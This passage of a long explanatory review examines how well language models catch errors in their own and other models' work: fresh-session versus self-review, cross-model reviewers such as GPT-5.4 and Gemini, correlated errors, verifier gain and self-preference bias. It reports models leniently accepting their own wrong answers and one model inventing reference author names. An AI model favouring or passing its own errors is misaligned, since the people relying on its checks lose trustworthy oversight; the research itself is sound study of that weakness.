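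The sub-agent condition is more informative because the sub-agent saw the request, as the self-reviewer did, but not the writing conversation. If that conversation were the main obstacle, the sub-agent should have done better than the self-reviewer, but it scored 3.3 points lower. The fresh-session reviewer, which saw neither, scored 4.8 points higher than the sub-agent. Taken at face value, the averages suggest that hiding the request helped and hiding the conversation didn't. I wouldn't put much weight on this, since the prompts differed slightly and the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. Still, the pattern doesn't favour Song's original explanation.

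Fresh-session reviews also don't seem to find different errors. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found. The overlap was 52% between two fresh-session reviews, 62% between two self-reviews and 60% between one of each. If fresh-session reviews caught errors that self-reviews missed because of the writing session, the mixed pairs should have had the lowest overlap.

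### How the scoring affects the comparison

Song's matching rule, described earlier, can credit a finding just because its line number matches, and it counts correct findings about unplanted defects as false alarms. These faults could bias the comparison between conditions, because the reviews may differ in how they cite locations and how many unplanted defects they report.

In run 1, the fresh sessions' reviews were mostly in English, while those in the other conditions were mostly in Korean, so the Korean keyword matching probably put only the fresh sessions at a disadvantage. But Song suggests that the model may reason better in English, which would have given the fresh sessions an advantage unrelated to the missing conversation. The first paper dismissed language as a full explanation, arguing that the sub-agent had also answered in English and still did worse. According to the later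 count, however, the sub-agent's run-1 reviews were mostly in Korean, which undermines that argument.

### Evidence from other experiments

No other group appears to have repeated Song's experiment. The nearest independent test is in *Self-Attribution Bias*, which had models write patches for real software issues and then rate from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct. The experimenters showed the same patch either in the user's message in a new context or as the model's own previous turn. They used the project's tests to check which patches worked.

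When the model rated patches in a new context, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The ratings of failing patches rose most, and this leniency would let errors through.

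This is better evidence for a fresh context than Song's, because the patch stays the same and the errors are the model's own. The bias was weaker or absent when models rated code from another source. If the same is true of planted errors, Song's design could understate the benefit of a fresh session. But rating a whole patch is easier than listing its errors.

The experiment also casts doubt on one of Song's reasons, because telling the model that it had written the patch didn't by itself produce the bias. The patch's place in the conversation mattered far more, so hiding the author's name from a reviewer is probably not enough to prevent the bias.

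*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) suggests that results could also vary between models because a model that checks thoroughly while writing leaves less for any later session to catch. Reviewing their own drafts had opposite effects for OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. The paper proposes that this happened because Claude Opus 4.7, running at high reasoning effort, had already caught most of what a reviewer could find by reading the code.

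### Asking questions and reviewing again

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether a fresh-session review improves if the reviewer can ask the author questions before a second round. Song called this method Dynamic Cross-Context Review (D-CCR) and used the same 30 pieces of work and the same model.

The first reviewer saw only the work, listed its findings and wrote follow-up questions. A model in a new session then answered the questions in the author's place. It saw the work and the questions but not the writing conversation, so it couldn't explain why the original author had made a choice. A second reviewer then examined the work in another new session. Depending on the variant, it also saw the questions, the questions with their answers, or nothing from the first round. It did not see the first reviewer's list of findings in any variant.

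The table gives averages per piece of work. For two rounds, the counts combine both reviews.

| What the second reviewer saw besides the work | Planted errors found, of 5 | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second round | 2.64 | 5.23 | 52.9% | 29.7% | 37.6% |
| Questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 59.1% | 19.7% | 29.3% |
| Questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 60.7% | 20.4% | 30.3% |
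| Nothing | 3.10 | 9.70 | 62.0% | 16.8% | 26.3% |

With questions and answers, false alarms rose by 62%, from 5.23 to 8.47. Recall also rose by about eight percentage points, although Song's later paper describes this result as a 62% increase "without improving recall". The second round found another 0.37 planted errors per piece of work and produced 3.24 more false alarms, or about nine false alarms for each new error, compared with about two for each error found in the first round.

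Song attributes the extra false alarms to pressure. He argues that once the first round has found the easy errors, a reviewer prompted to find new ones invents them. But the variant with the most false alarms was the one in which the second reviewer saw nothing from the first round. Song's explanation can't account for that result, because that reviewer had no way of knowing that a first round had taken place.

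Adding together two separate lists of findings better explains why two rounds scored lower. A single review produced 9.3 findings on average, and two unconnected reviews produced 18.4, almost twice as many. Many of the second review's correct findings repeated the first's, while its false alarms added to the total. Song's precision measure also counts duplicates against the reviewer. If a user merged the duplicates before reading the list, precision would be about 34% for one round and 26% for two rounds with questions and answers. F1, calculated from the averages, would be about 41% for one round and 37% for two. Two rounds would still score lower, but by roughly four points instead of seven.

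Reviewers who saw questions and answers could end up reviewing the answers instead of the work, which Song calls review target drift. In a pilot, the prompt also asked the second reviewer to verify the author's answers. In one case, three of the reviewer's four new findings criticised the answers rather than identifying errors in the work. Song then told reviewers to use the answers only for reference, and false alarms in the pilot fell from 11.4 to 10.5.

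The F1 scores in this experiment aren't comparable with those in the first one. A single fresh-session review scored 37.6% here and 28.6% there, on the same work. Song attributes the difference to a new matching rule that handles Korean word endings better and also accepts approximate text matches. That can't be the whole explanation, because a matching rule doesn't change how many findings a reviewer writes, and the reviews here contained 9.3 findings on average, or 7.9 without duplicates, compared with 4.5 in the first experiment.

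Song recommends using any extra computation for parallel reviews. When he ran three independent fresh-session reviews and kept the findings that at least two agreed on, F1 rose from 37.6% to 39.3%. This gain is small for two extra reviews, partly because the reviews overlap. Two separate reviews together found 62% of the planted errors. If each finds 53% and their hits are independent, together they should find 78%. By the formula given earlier, the correlation between their hits is about 0.6, so a second fresh session with the same model and prompt mostly finds the same errors.

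Giving a fresh session a different assignment may help more than repeating the same review. Song used fresh sessions to check the draft of his first paper. One found 15 errors, mainly in the numbers and sections. A later one that concentrated on the references found ten errors the first had missed, including invented or incorrect author names in seven of the 15 reference entries. This is a single case without a control, but the errors occurred naturally.

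## Adding a reviewer from a different model

When Claude Opus 4.6 reviews its work in two fresh sessions, the second review mostly finds what the first one found. A model from another company was trained differently, so it may miss different errors. Song tested this in his cross-model study (revised version, available in October 2026). One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found more planted errors than two reviews by Claude. But GPT-5.4 alone found as many as the two Claude reviews combined, so the gain may simply come from using a better reviewer.

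Song reused the 30 pieces of work and 150 planted errors from his earlier experiment. The outside reviewers were GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller, cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each reviewed every piece three times with the original request and three times without it, for a total of 540 sessions. With the 360 same-model reviews from the earlier experiment, the study covers 900 sessions under ten conditions. Song left out the self-review run he couldn't verify and 14 outside-model sessions that crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output.

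| Review | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with request | 32.3% | 28.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4, work only | 32.1% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work only | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.3% |
| Claude, fresh session, work only | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Claude, single self-review | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work only | 27.0% | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with request | 26.8% | 30.6% | 24.9% |
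| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with request | 24.0% | 35.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude, sub-agent, with request | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Claude, second review in the same session | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |

GPT-5.4 ranked first, but its 3.7-point lead over Claude's fresh-session review isn't statistically significant (p = 1.00 after correction for nine comparisons). The two may still differ in quality, since the test had only 30 pairs and the fresh-session score had varied by 13.5 points between runs. Song compared the other conditions only with the fresh session, so he didn't test GPT-5.4's 8.5-point lead over the sub-agent, which also saw the request.

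Gemini 2.5 Flash offered no advantage over the author model. Its findings were right slightly more often than any other reviewer's, but it found the fewest planted errors, and its F1 was no higher than that of an ordinary self-review. With the request visible, GPT-5.4 beat Flash by 8.3 points, which is more than the spread among the four Claude conditions. The p-value for that gap is 0.020 without correction, or 0.071 if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. The choice of outside model therefore probably matters more than whether the reviewer is an outside model at all, although Song tested only one model at each level of capability.

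GPT-5.4 may also have had an unintended advantage, access to the list of planted errors. It ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which can read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. No identifier or file from the list appears in GPT-5.4's findings, but it could still have had access.

### Counting what two reviews find

Song's main comparison takes one review of each piece of work by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, both without the request. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so 21 were found only by Claude and 29 only by GPT-5.4. Together they found

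56 + 64 − 35 = 85 errors, or 56.7%.

Two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64, or 42.7%. The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0, p = 0.006).

GPT-5.4 caught 42.7% of all the errors. If its hits had been independent of Claude's, it would have caught the same share of the 56 errors Claude caught, or about 24, and the two models together would have caught 56 + 64 − 24 = 96. They actually caught 85, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between their hits. Two separate Claude reviews in Song's multi-round experiment had a correlation of about 0.6, though under a different matching rule.

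The lower correlation suggests that a different model helps, but GPT-5.4 also found more errors than a typical Claude review. Claude's other two fresh-session runs found only 37 and 29. Even if the run that found 37 had been independent of the first run, which found 56, the two together would have found about 79 errors. That is fewer than the mixed pair's 85, so lower correlation alone can't explain the mixed pair's advantage.

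Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews is more informative about the value of using a different model. On the 29 pieces of work for which both GPT-5.4 sessions succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The difference of 4.1 percentage points isn't significant (p = 0.18, confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). Someone who can use GPT-5.4 twice may therefore gain little by replacing one of its reviews with Claude's. Separating the effect of a reviewer's strength from the effect of its being a different model would take an experiment in which each model writes work and reviews the other's, as Song recommends.

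The mixed pair's lead over two Claude reviews also varies by run. Across all the combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The headline result is at the top of both ranges, but even the worst mixed pair beat the best Claude pair. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found by at least one reviewer from 56.7% to 58.0%, which is only two more errors.

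Averaged over all runs, two fresh-session Claude reviews both found 52% of the errors that at least one of them found. This overlap was 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% for Claude and Flash. Different detection rates could explain part of the drop without any difference in blind spots. GPT-5.4 finds roughly 38% of the errors and Claude 27%, so even if GPT-5.4 caught everything that Claude caught, their overlap would be about 71%.

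The two models don't seem to specialise in different kinds of error either. With the request visible, GPT-5.4 had higher recall than Claude's fresh-session review on all five types of planted error. It found 53% of the internal contradictions to Claude's 37%, and 34% of the recoverability gaps to Claude's 19%. The two were almost level on missing functions (21% and 19%).

### Evidence from other material

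Song also had Claude analyse 12 news articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, and used 43 errors from PolitiFact's own analyses as the reference. Over three reviews each, Claude found 24 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 33. Together they found 37, so Claude's reviews added four errors to GPT-5.4's. This is again consistent with GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer, although 12 articles are too few to settle much.

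A check on older data found no clear gain from mixing models. Song took published verdicts on 900 model responses, 649 of which contained errors. In one arm, GPT-4 or Llama 2 70B checked its own responses twice with differently worded prompts. In the other, Claude 3 Opus did one of the two checks instead. The mixed pairs' recall was 0.5 points higher, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. Mixing raised both recall and false alarms on GPT-4's responses and lowered both on Llama's. Differences in how readily the reviewers reject responses would produce this pattern. The verdicts came from early-2024 models, so the result is weak evidence about lists of errors from current ones.

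In a security audit of two C libraries, Song compared changing the model with changing the assignment. Three models each reviewed the code as an attacker, a defender and an architect. Defect lists from the same model with two different assignments overlapped by 23% on average, and lists from two models with the same assignment overlapped by 15%. But nobody checked whether the reported defects were real, and two lists of invented defects would also overlap very little.

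### Code, tutorials and scripts

Claude did best on the code and the outside models on the tutorials.

| Reviewer | Code | Tutorials | Presentation scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, fresh session, work only | 40.7% | 24.5% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work only | 23.4% | 38.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4, with request | 37.2% | 42.1% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4, work only | 29.8% | 40.7% | 25.8% |

On the tutorials, all six outside-model conditions scored higher (30.1% to 42.1%) than any of the four Claude conditions (17.4% to 24.5%). Song suggests that a different model has different expectations about consistency and completeness in prose, while the author model understands the structure of its own code. He didn't test either explanation, and each column covers only ten pieces of work.

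Claude's lead on code is less convincing because it comes from precision. GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the planted errors in the code (40.0% to Claude's 36.7%), but only 35.6% of its findings matched a planted error, compared with 46.9% of Claude's. Under Song's scoring, GPT-5.4 would lose points if it reported more genuine defects that nobody had planted. To tell whether it did, someone would have to check the unmatched findings by hand, which Song hasn't done. His advice to prefer the author model for code and an outside model for documentation is therefore much better supported for documentation.

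### Withholding the request

Without the request, F1 rose by 3.0 points for Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fell by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song tested none of these changes for significance. Flash's gain depends heavily on how Song counts failed sessions, because eight of the 14 were Flash reviews without the request. Counting failures as empty reviews reduces Flash's gain to 0.9 points and turns GPT-5.4's loss into a gain of 0.9.

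All three models found more planted errors when they didn't see the request. Recall rose by 1.4 points for GPT-5.4, 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.9 for Flash, while precision fell by about one point for each model. This fits Song's hypothesis that seeing the request narrows what a reviewer looks for.

GPT-5.4's average barely changed without the request, but its F1 fell from 37.2% to 29.8% on code and rose from 15.4% to 25.8% on presentation scripts. A code reviewer may need the request to recognise an error, as with the averaging function at the start. It is less clear why seeing the request would hurt so much on scripts. With ten scripts and no confidence intervals, chance could account for much of that difference.

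### Tools the reviewer doesn't know

Outside models also raise false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge. Song searched the 1,995 false alarms from these reviewers for keywords and attributed 187 of them (9.4%) to such gaps. Of these, 136 were claims that a feature or tool specific to the author model didn't exist. Several of the scripts were about recent AI tools, and a model has no record of a tool released after its training data ends. The rate was highest for Flash with the request (13%) and lowest for GPT-5.4 without it (8%). Song didn't validate the keyword search, so these rates are approximate.

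Using the author model as the reviewer avoids many of these complaints, but it can miss real errors. If the author wrongly believes that a tool exists and includes it in the work, a reviewer with the same belief will accept it.

Severity labels don't help much in sorting an outside model's findings. Outside reviewers labelled 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of their false alarms. Reading only the findings labelled major or critical would raise precision from about 28% to 33%. For Claude's reviews, the same filter would raise it from about 25% to 40%, because Claude labelled only 28% of its false alarms as major or critical. In both cases, the filter would remove a large share of the correct findings.

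### How often different models make the same mistake

Song's study covers only four models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, mostly using the models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. To avoid counting agreement on correct answers, they measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

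On Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% at random.

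This matters for a reviewer that checks an answer by solving the problem again and comparing results. Suppose the author and the reviewer both answer a question incorrectly, and it has three wrong options. If their errors were random, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time, and the reviewer would accept it. At the rate on Helm, the reviewer would accept 60% of these wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

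Choosing a reviewer from another company reduces this problem only slightly. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by 2.2 points on Helm and 6.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Both figures are adjusted for accuracy, and the Hugging Face figure is also adjusted for other features such as shared architecture. Accuracy had a larger effect than sharing a company on Helm, where agreement rose by about 5.5 points with each one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy. If this pattern continues, better models will be less independent as reviewers of one another. Some of the pattern may come from faulty answer keys, since two accurate models that both answer correctly would be counted as sharing an error if the key is wrong.

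These figures concern which wrong answer two models choose once both have erred. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models err on the same items. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority answer of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation φ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

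k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more such judges could never raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority vote of all nine was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

The panel fell short of independent judges, and Kohli attributes only 7% of that shortfall to some items being harder than others. But he measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, and an item that people find easy may still be hard for every model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also reports a large loss of independence. Its ten judges carried as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and neither model family nor prompt style explained their shared errors.

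### The precedent in software engineering

Engineers relied on independent errors long before language models existed. In multi-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority output. The method works best if the versions rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions meet this condition.

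Students at two American universities worked separately to write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran the accepted versions on a million more. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. Given each version's own failure rate, independence predicts only about 126 such tests, and the observed number was 100 standard deviations higher.

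Knight and Leveson suggest that the programs failed together because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with an angle of either zero or 180 degrees, depending on which point is in the middle. Knight and Leveson didn't think an ambiguous specification was to blame. Sharing a university didn't explain the joint failures either, since every common fault in their preliminary analysis occurred at both universities.

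Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with language models. They gave the same specification to five coding tools running 23 models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million further inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs had the same geometric fault. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so the programs could wrongly conclude that the points didn't fit.

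The fault appeared in programs written with different companies' tools. There were 158 pairs of programs from different coding tools in which both programs had failed at least once, and in 87 of them both failed on exactly the same inputs. No accepted program written with OpenAI's Codex failed, so comparing any faulty program with one of those would have exposed the fault. The second program would help in that case because it is correct, which makes the result hard to interpret for the same reason as GPT-5.4's results in Song's study.

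Voting still helped even though the programs' failures were correlated. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority output, which reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Over half of the individual failures came from one bad program, which the other two in its group could outvote. But the vote could still go wrong when two of the three programs had the same geometric fault.

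That experiment used a single specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30% when one model had written all five programs. However, these results cover only the mistakes models make when writing programs, and a reviewer may still catch a mistake that it would have made itself.

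## Thirty-seven models checking each other's answers

Song's cross-model study had one author model and three outside reviewers, too few to separate the effect of a reviewer's strength from the effect of how closely it was related to the author model. Lu and colleagues tested far more pairings in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, published in December 2025. They used 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, drawn from four families: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3, and a set of small DeepSeek models. Sixteen are base models, which have only learned to continue text. The other 21 are post-trained, meaning their developers trained them further to follow instructions or to reason.

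The models answered questions from nine datasets. Six already existed: GSM8K (word problems), AIME (competition mathematics), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science), and two sets of MMLU exam questions, one in the sciences and one in the social sciences. Lu and colleagues generated the other three, with 1,000 problems each: Sudoku, 4×4 matrix multiplication, and 3SAT. A 3SAT problem lists conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or d is true", and the solver must choose values that satisfy every condition.

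The review prompt described the author's response as a student's, so a model checking its own answer had no label telling it so.

The main comparison uses the 21 post-trained models as both authors and reviewers. This gives 441 pairings: 21 of a model with itself, 96 of two models from the same family, and 324 of models from different families. A separate comparison of reviewing before and after post-training uses the base models.

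### Verifier gain

Verifier gain, the rise in accuracy from keeping only the accepted answers, follows from three rates. Let p be the author's accuracy, t the share of correct answers the reviewer accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. Out of all answers, the reviewer accepts p·t that are correct and (1 − p)·f that are wrong, so

gain = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f) − p

In the earlier example, an author model gets 60 of 100 answers right and a reviewer accepts 54 of those 60. The gain depends on how many of the 40 wrong answers the reviewer also accepts.

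| Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Verifier gain | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 40 (40%) | 54/70 = 77% | 17 points | 78% |
| 28 of 40 (70%) | 54/82 = 66% | 6 points | 66% |
| 36 of 40 (90%) | 54/90 = 60% | 0 points | 58% |

The gain is positive only if the reviewer accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. A reviewer can have a high share of right verdicts without meeting this condition. If the author is right 90% of the time and the reviewer accepts everything, 90% of the verdicts are right but the gain is zero.

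Lu and colleagues validated the measure with rejection sampling, in which the author answers a question again whenever the reviewer rejects its answer. They found that verifier gain predicted how much retrying improved accuracy. The first row of the table shows why. The reviewer rejects 30% of answers, so if the author has a 60% chance of being right on every attempt, one retry raises accuracy from 60% to 54% + 0.3 × 60% = 72%. A second retry raises it to 75.6%, and with unlimited retries it approaches 77%.

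That calculation holds only if the author's answers vary between attempts. If the author always solves the same 60 questions and always fails the other 40, retrying leaves accuracy at 60%, however good the reviewer is. A user could still benefit by discarding the answers the reviewer rejects, because 77% of the rest would be correct. Verifier gain is therefore a more reliable measure of the benefit of filtering answers than of the benefit of retrying.

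*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already named varied answers as a condition for improvement. (This is a different Song from the one who ran the cross-context experiments.) The paper's "generation-verification gap", a forerunner of verifier gain, measures how much accuracy rises when many answers to the same question are filtered by a reviewer's scores.

### Own answers, relatives' answers and strangers' answers

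Models generally gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of other families. They also tended to gain little from checking answers from the same family. The disadvantage was clearer for larger models and for post-trained ones, and Lu and colleagues attribute it to models accepting wrong answers.

Part of the difference in gain could be arithmetic, though. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. If it checks its own answers and 90% of them are right, the gain is 5 points. If it checks an author that is right 60% of the time, the gain is 17 points. A strong model would gain less from checking itself even if it were no more lenient toward its own answers, because it makes fewer errors to remove. Comparing how often reviewers accept wrong answers avoids this problem, but a strong author's errors may also be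 harder to spot.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) allowed for that too in *Verification Mirage*. They had six small open models answer questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. The researchers used a regression to separate three influences on acceptance: how lenient the reviewer is in general, how convincing the author's errors are to all reviewers, and whether reviewer and author are the same model.

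All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors by other models, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At these ratios, a reviewer that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 78% and 93% of its own. This is stronger evidence of a penalty for self-checking than a difference in average gain would be, although it comes from small models reading images. The models were also poor reviewers overall, accepting an average of 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

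### How similarity affects wrong acceptances

If models are worse at checking their own answers because the reviewer and author reason alike, they should also be worse at checking answers from similar models. Lu and colleagues tested this on twelve post-trained models, the three smallest from each family, none with more than 14 billion parameters. They used a separate program to turn each solution into a list of numbers representing its content, and counted two models as similar if their solutions to the same problems had similar lists on average.

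Wrong acceptances rose with similarity in both the 24 same-family pairings and the 108 cross-family pairings. In the cross-family pairings, verifier gain fell as similarity increased. Within families, the gains were too small to show a strong relationship.

Lu and colleagues also measured similarity by the probability the reviewer assigned to the author's text. Some text, such as Llama 3's short, conventional answers, is predictable for any model, so they subtracted each author's average probability across all reviewers. Reviewers again accepted more wrong answers from authors whose text was relatively predictable to them, and across families the gain again fell.

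These results are correlations, and the models also differ in strength. Two strong models will often write similar solutions because both are right, and the few errors they make may be hard to detect. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models also tend to share wrong answers. The family labels are imprecise as well. DeepSeek made the four models in its family by training Qwen models on the output of its much larger R1, so pairing one of them with Qwen2.5 counts as cross-family even though the two share an ancestor. If anything, this should make the advantage of checking across families look smaller than it is.

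### Why post-training weakens self-checking

Lu and colleagues compared how well Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models review answers with and without post-training. After post-training, the models rejected fewer of their own correct answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and they gained less from self-checking. Both families became better at checking other families' answers, especially Qwen3.

Lu and colleagues attribute the change to "reasoning post-training" in their abstract, but it also appeared in Qwen2.5, whose outputs rarely show the self-checking typical of reasoning models. *Beyond Solving*, a version of the paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, has an abstract that attributes the change to post-training in general, which fits the comparison better. Post-training also raised solving accuracy, by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3, so the arithmetic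 effect described above explains some of the fall in self-checking gain, but it can't explain the higher rate of wrong acceptances.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from checking their answers because they have already checked them while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me verify" and "I made". At least one appeared in 96% of one reasoning family's outputs and 73% of the other's, compared with 1–2% for the older families. Suppose a model makes 40 errors while solving and corrects the 25 it can recognise. A later review by the same model can find only the remaining 15, which it has already missed once. A model from another family may recognise some of them.

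The phrase count is a crude measure because a single "wait" is enough for a solution to be counted, and longer solutions are more likely to contain one. In He et al.'s sample, models' reflections on their own reasoning often led nowhere.

A rival explanation is that models are biased towards reasoning that resembles their own, and Lu and colleagues treat the similarity results as evidence of such a bias. A third possibility is that the reviewer makes the same mistake as the author. Jin and colleagues' results favour the third explanation, at least for medical images. When their models answered the questions again without seeing the original wrong answer, 79.0% of the new answers matched the old error or were compatible with it. A preference for familiar text can't explain this, because the models weren't shown the earlier answer. However, such matches are more likely on questions with few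 possible answers.

These explanations aren't mutually exclusive, but an experiment could help separate them. If prior checking is the cause, Qwen3 should be a more useful reviewer of answers it wrote with its reasoning mode off. If the cause is a bias towards familiar reasoning, the improvement should be smaller.

Weak self-checking also doesn't seem to be an inevitable result of training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models became much better at judging their own solutions after training on that task, and better at judging another model's too. Training only to solve problems improved judging slightly at best and sometimes made it worse. This may be why, in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning judged its own answers less well than a Qwen model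 of similar size.

### Earlier evidence on self-preference

The idea that models favour familiar work comes from research on self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, studied it using summaries of news articles that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had written. They showed a model two summaries, one of them its own, and asked which was better or which it had written.

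If two models judge the same pairs of summaries purely on quality, their preferences for their own work should add up to 1, because preferring one summary more means preferring the other less. The sums exceeded 1, so at least some of the preference was bias. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text better or worse, self-preference rose and fell roughly in line with recognition. On one of the two article collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the other summary when it was falsely labelled as theirs.

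The models were unreliable judges, however. Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the two summaries swapped places, and GPT-4 reversed 25%. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over both orders to reduce this effect.

Later work questioned how much of the measured preference is bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model facing a much weaker rival may be right to prefer its own answer every time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) objects that evaluators are hard to compare in studies like Panickssery and colleagues', because each one judges a different set of rivals. The literature survey in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes a test of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. It also cites evidence that judges prefer text they find predictable,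 whoever wrote it.

That last finding agrees with Lu and colleagues' second similarity measure. Familiarity may therefore matter more than authorship, and a reviewer could favour another model's work if its style is familiar. The bias also seems to depend on the task. It is clearest when models compare the quality of free-form text, while *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or none when four models decided whether to accept corrections that a program had verified.

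### When checking is easier than solving

Lu and colleagues found that answers to Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and AIME problems were easier to check than would be expected from how hard the problems were to solve, and that checking them brought larger gains in all three kinds of pairing. The gains were smaller for knowledge questions and matrix multiplication.

Their explanation is that some answers can be tested without repeating the work that produced them. To check a completed Sudoku grid, a reviewer looks for repeated digits in each row, column and box, without having to search for the right digits. It can check a proposed 3SAT solution by testing each condition in turn. But to check the date of a treaty from memory, the reviewer has to know the date, in which case it could have answered the question itself.

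Lu and colleagues also appeal to computational complexity. For Sudoku and 3SAT, the time to find a solution can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while the time to check one grows far more slowly. But their Sudoku grids had only 12 empty cells out of 81, and their 3SAT problems had at most eight variables, which allows at most 256 possible solutions. For problems this small, the ease of checking one condition at a time probably matters more than the theoretical difficulty of the search.

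They see no clear way to check a matrix product without effectively recomputing it, but a reviewer could multiply both the proposed product and the original matrices by a random list of numbers and compare the results. For 4×4 matrices, this takes 48 multiplications instead of 64, so it would save little.

The argument fits school mathematics less well, because checking a word problem often means solving it again. *Mind the Gap* suggests that models' training data contains many examples of people checking mathematics. AIME may also be a special case, since the dataset includes problems from as far back as 1983, which some models may have seen.

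*Mind the Gap* had found the same difference between facts and puzzles in base models. The table shows its results for three Qwen2 models on 3,610 trivia questions and 288 Sudoku puzzles with 4×4 grids. The gain is the rise in accuracy, in percentage points, after the model filtered its own answers. For trivia, the table gives the better result of two filtering methods.

| Model | Trivia, accuracy | Trivia, gain | Sudoku, accuracy | Sudoku, gain |
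|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
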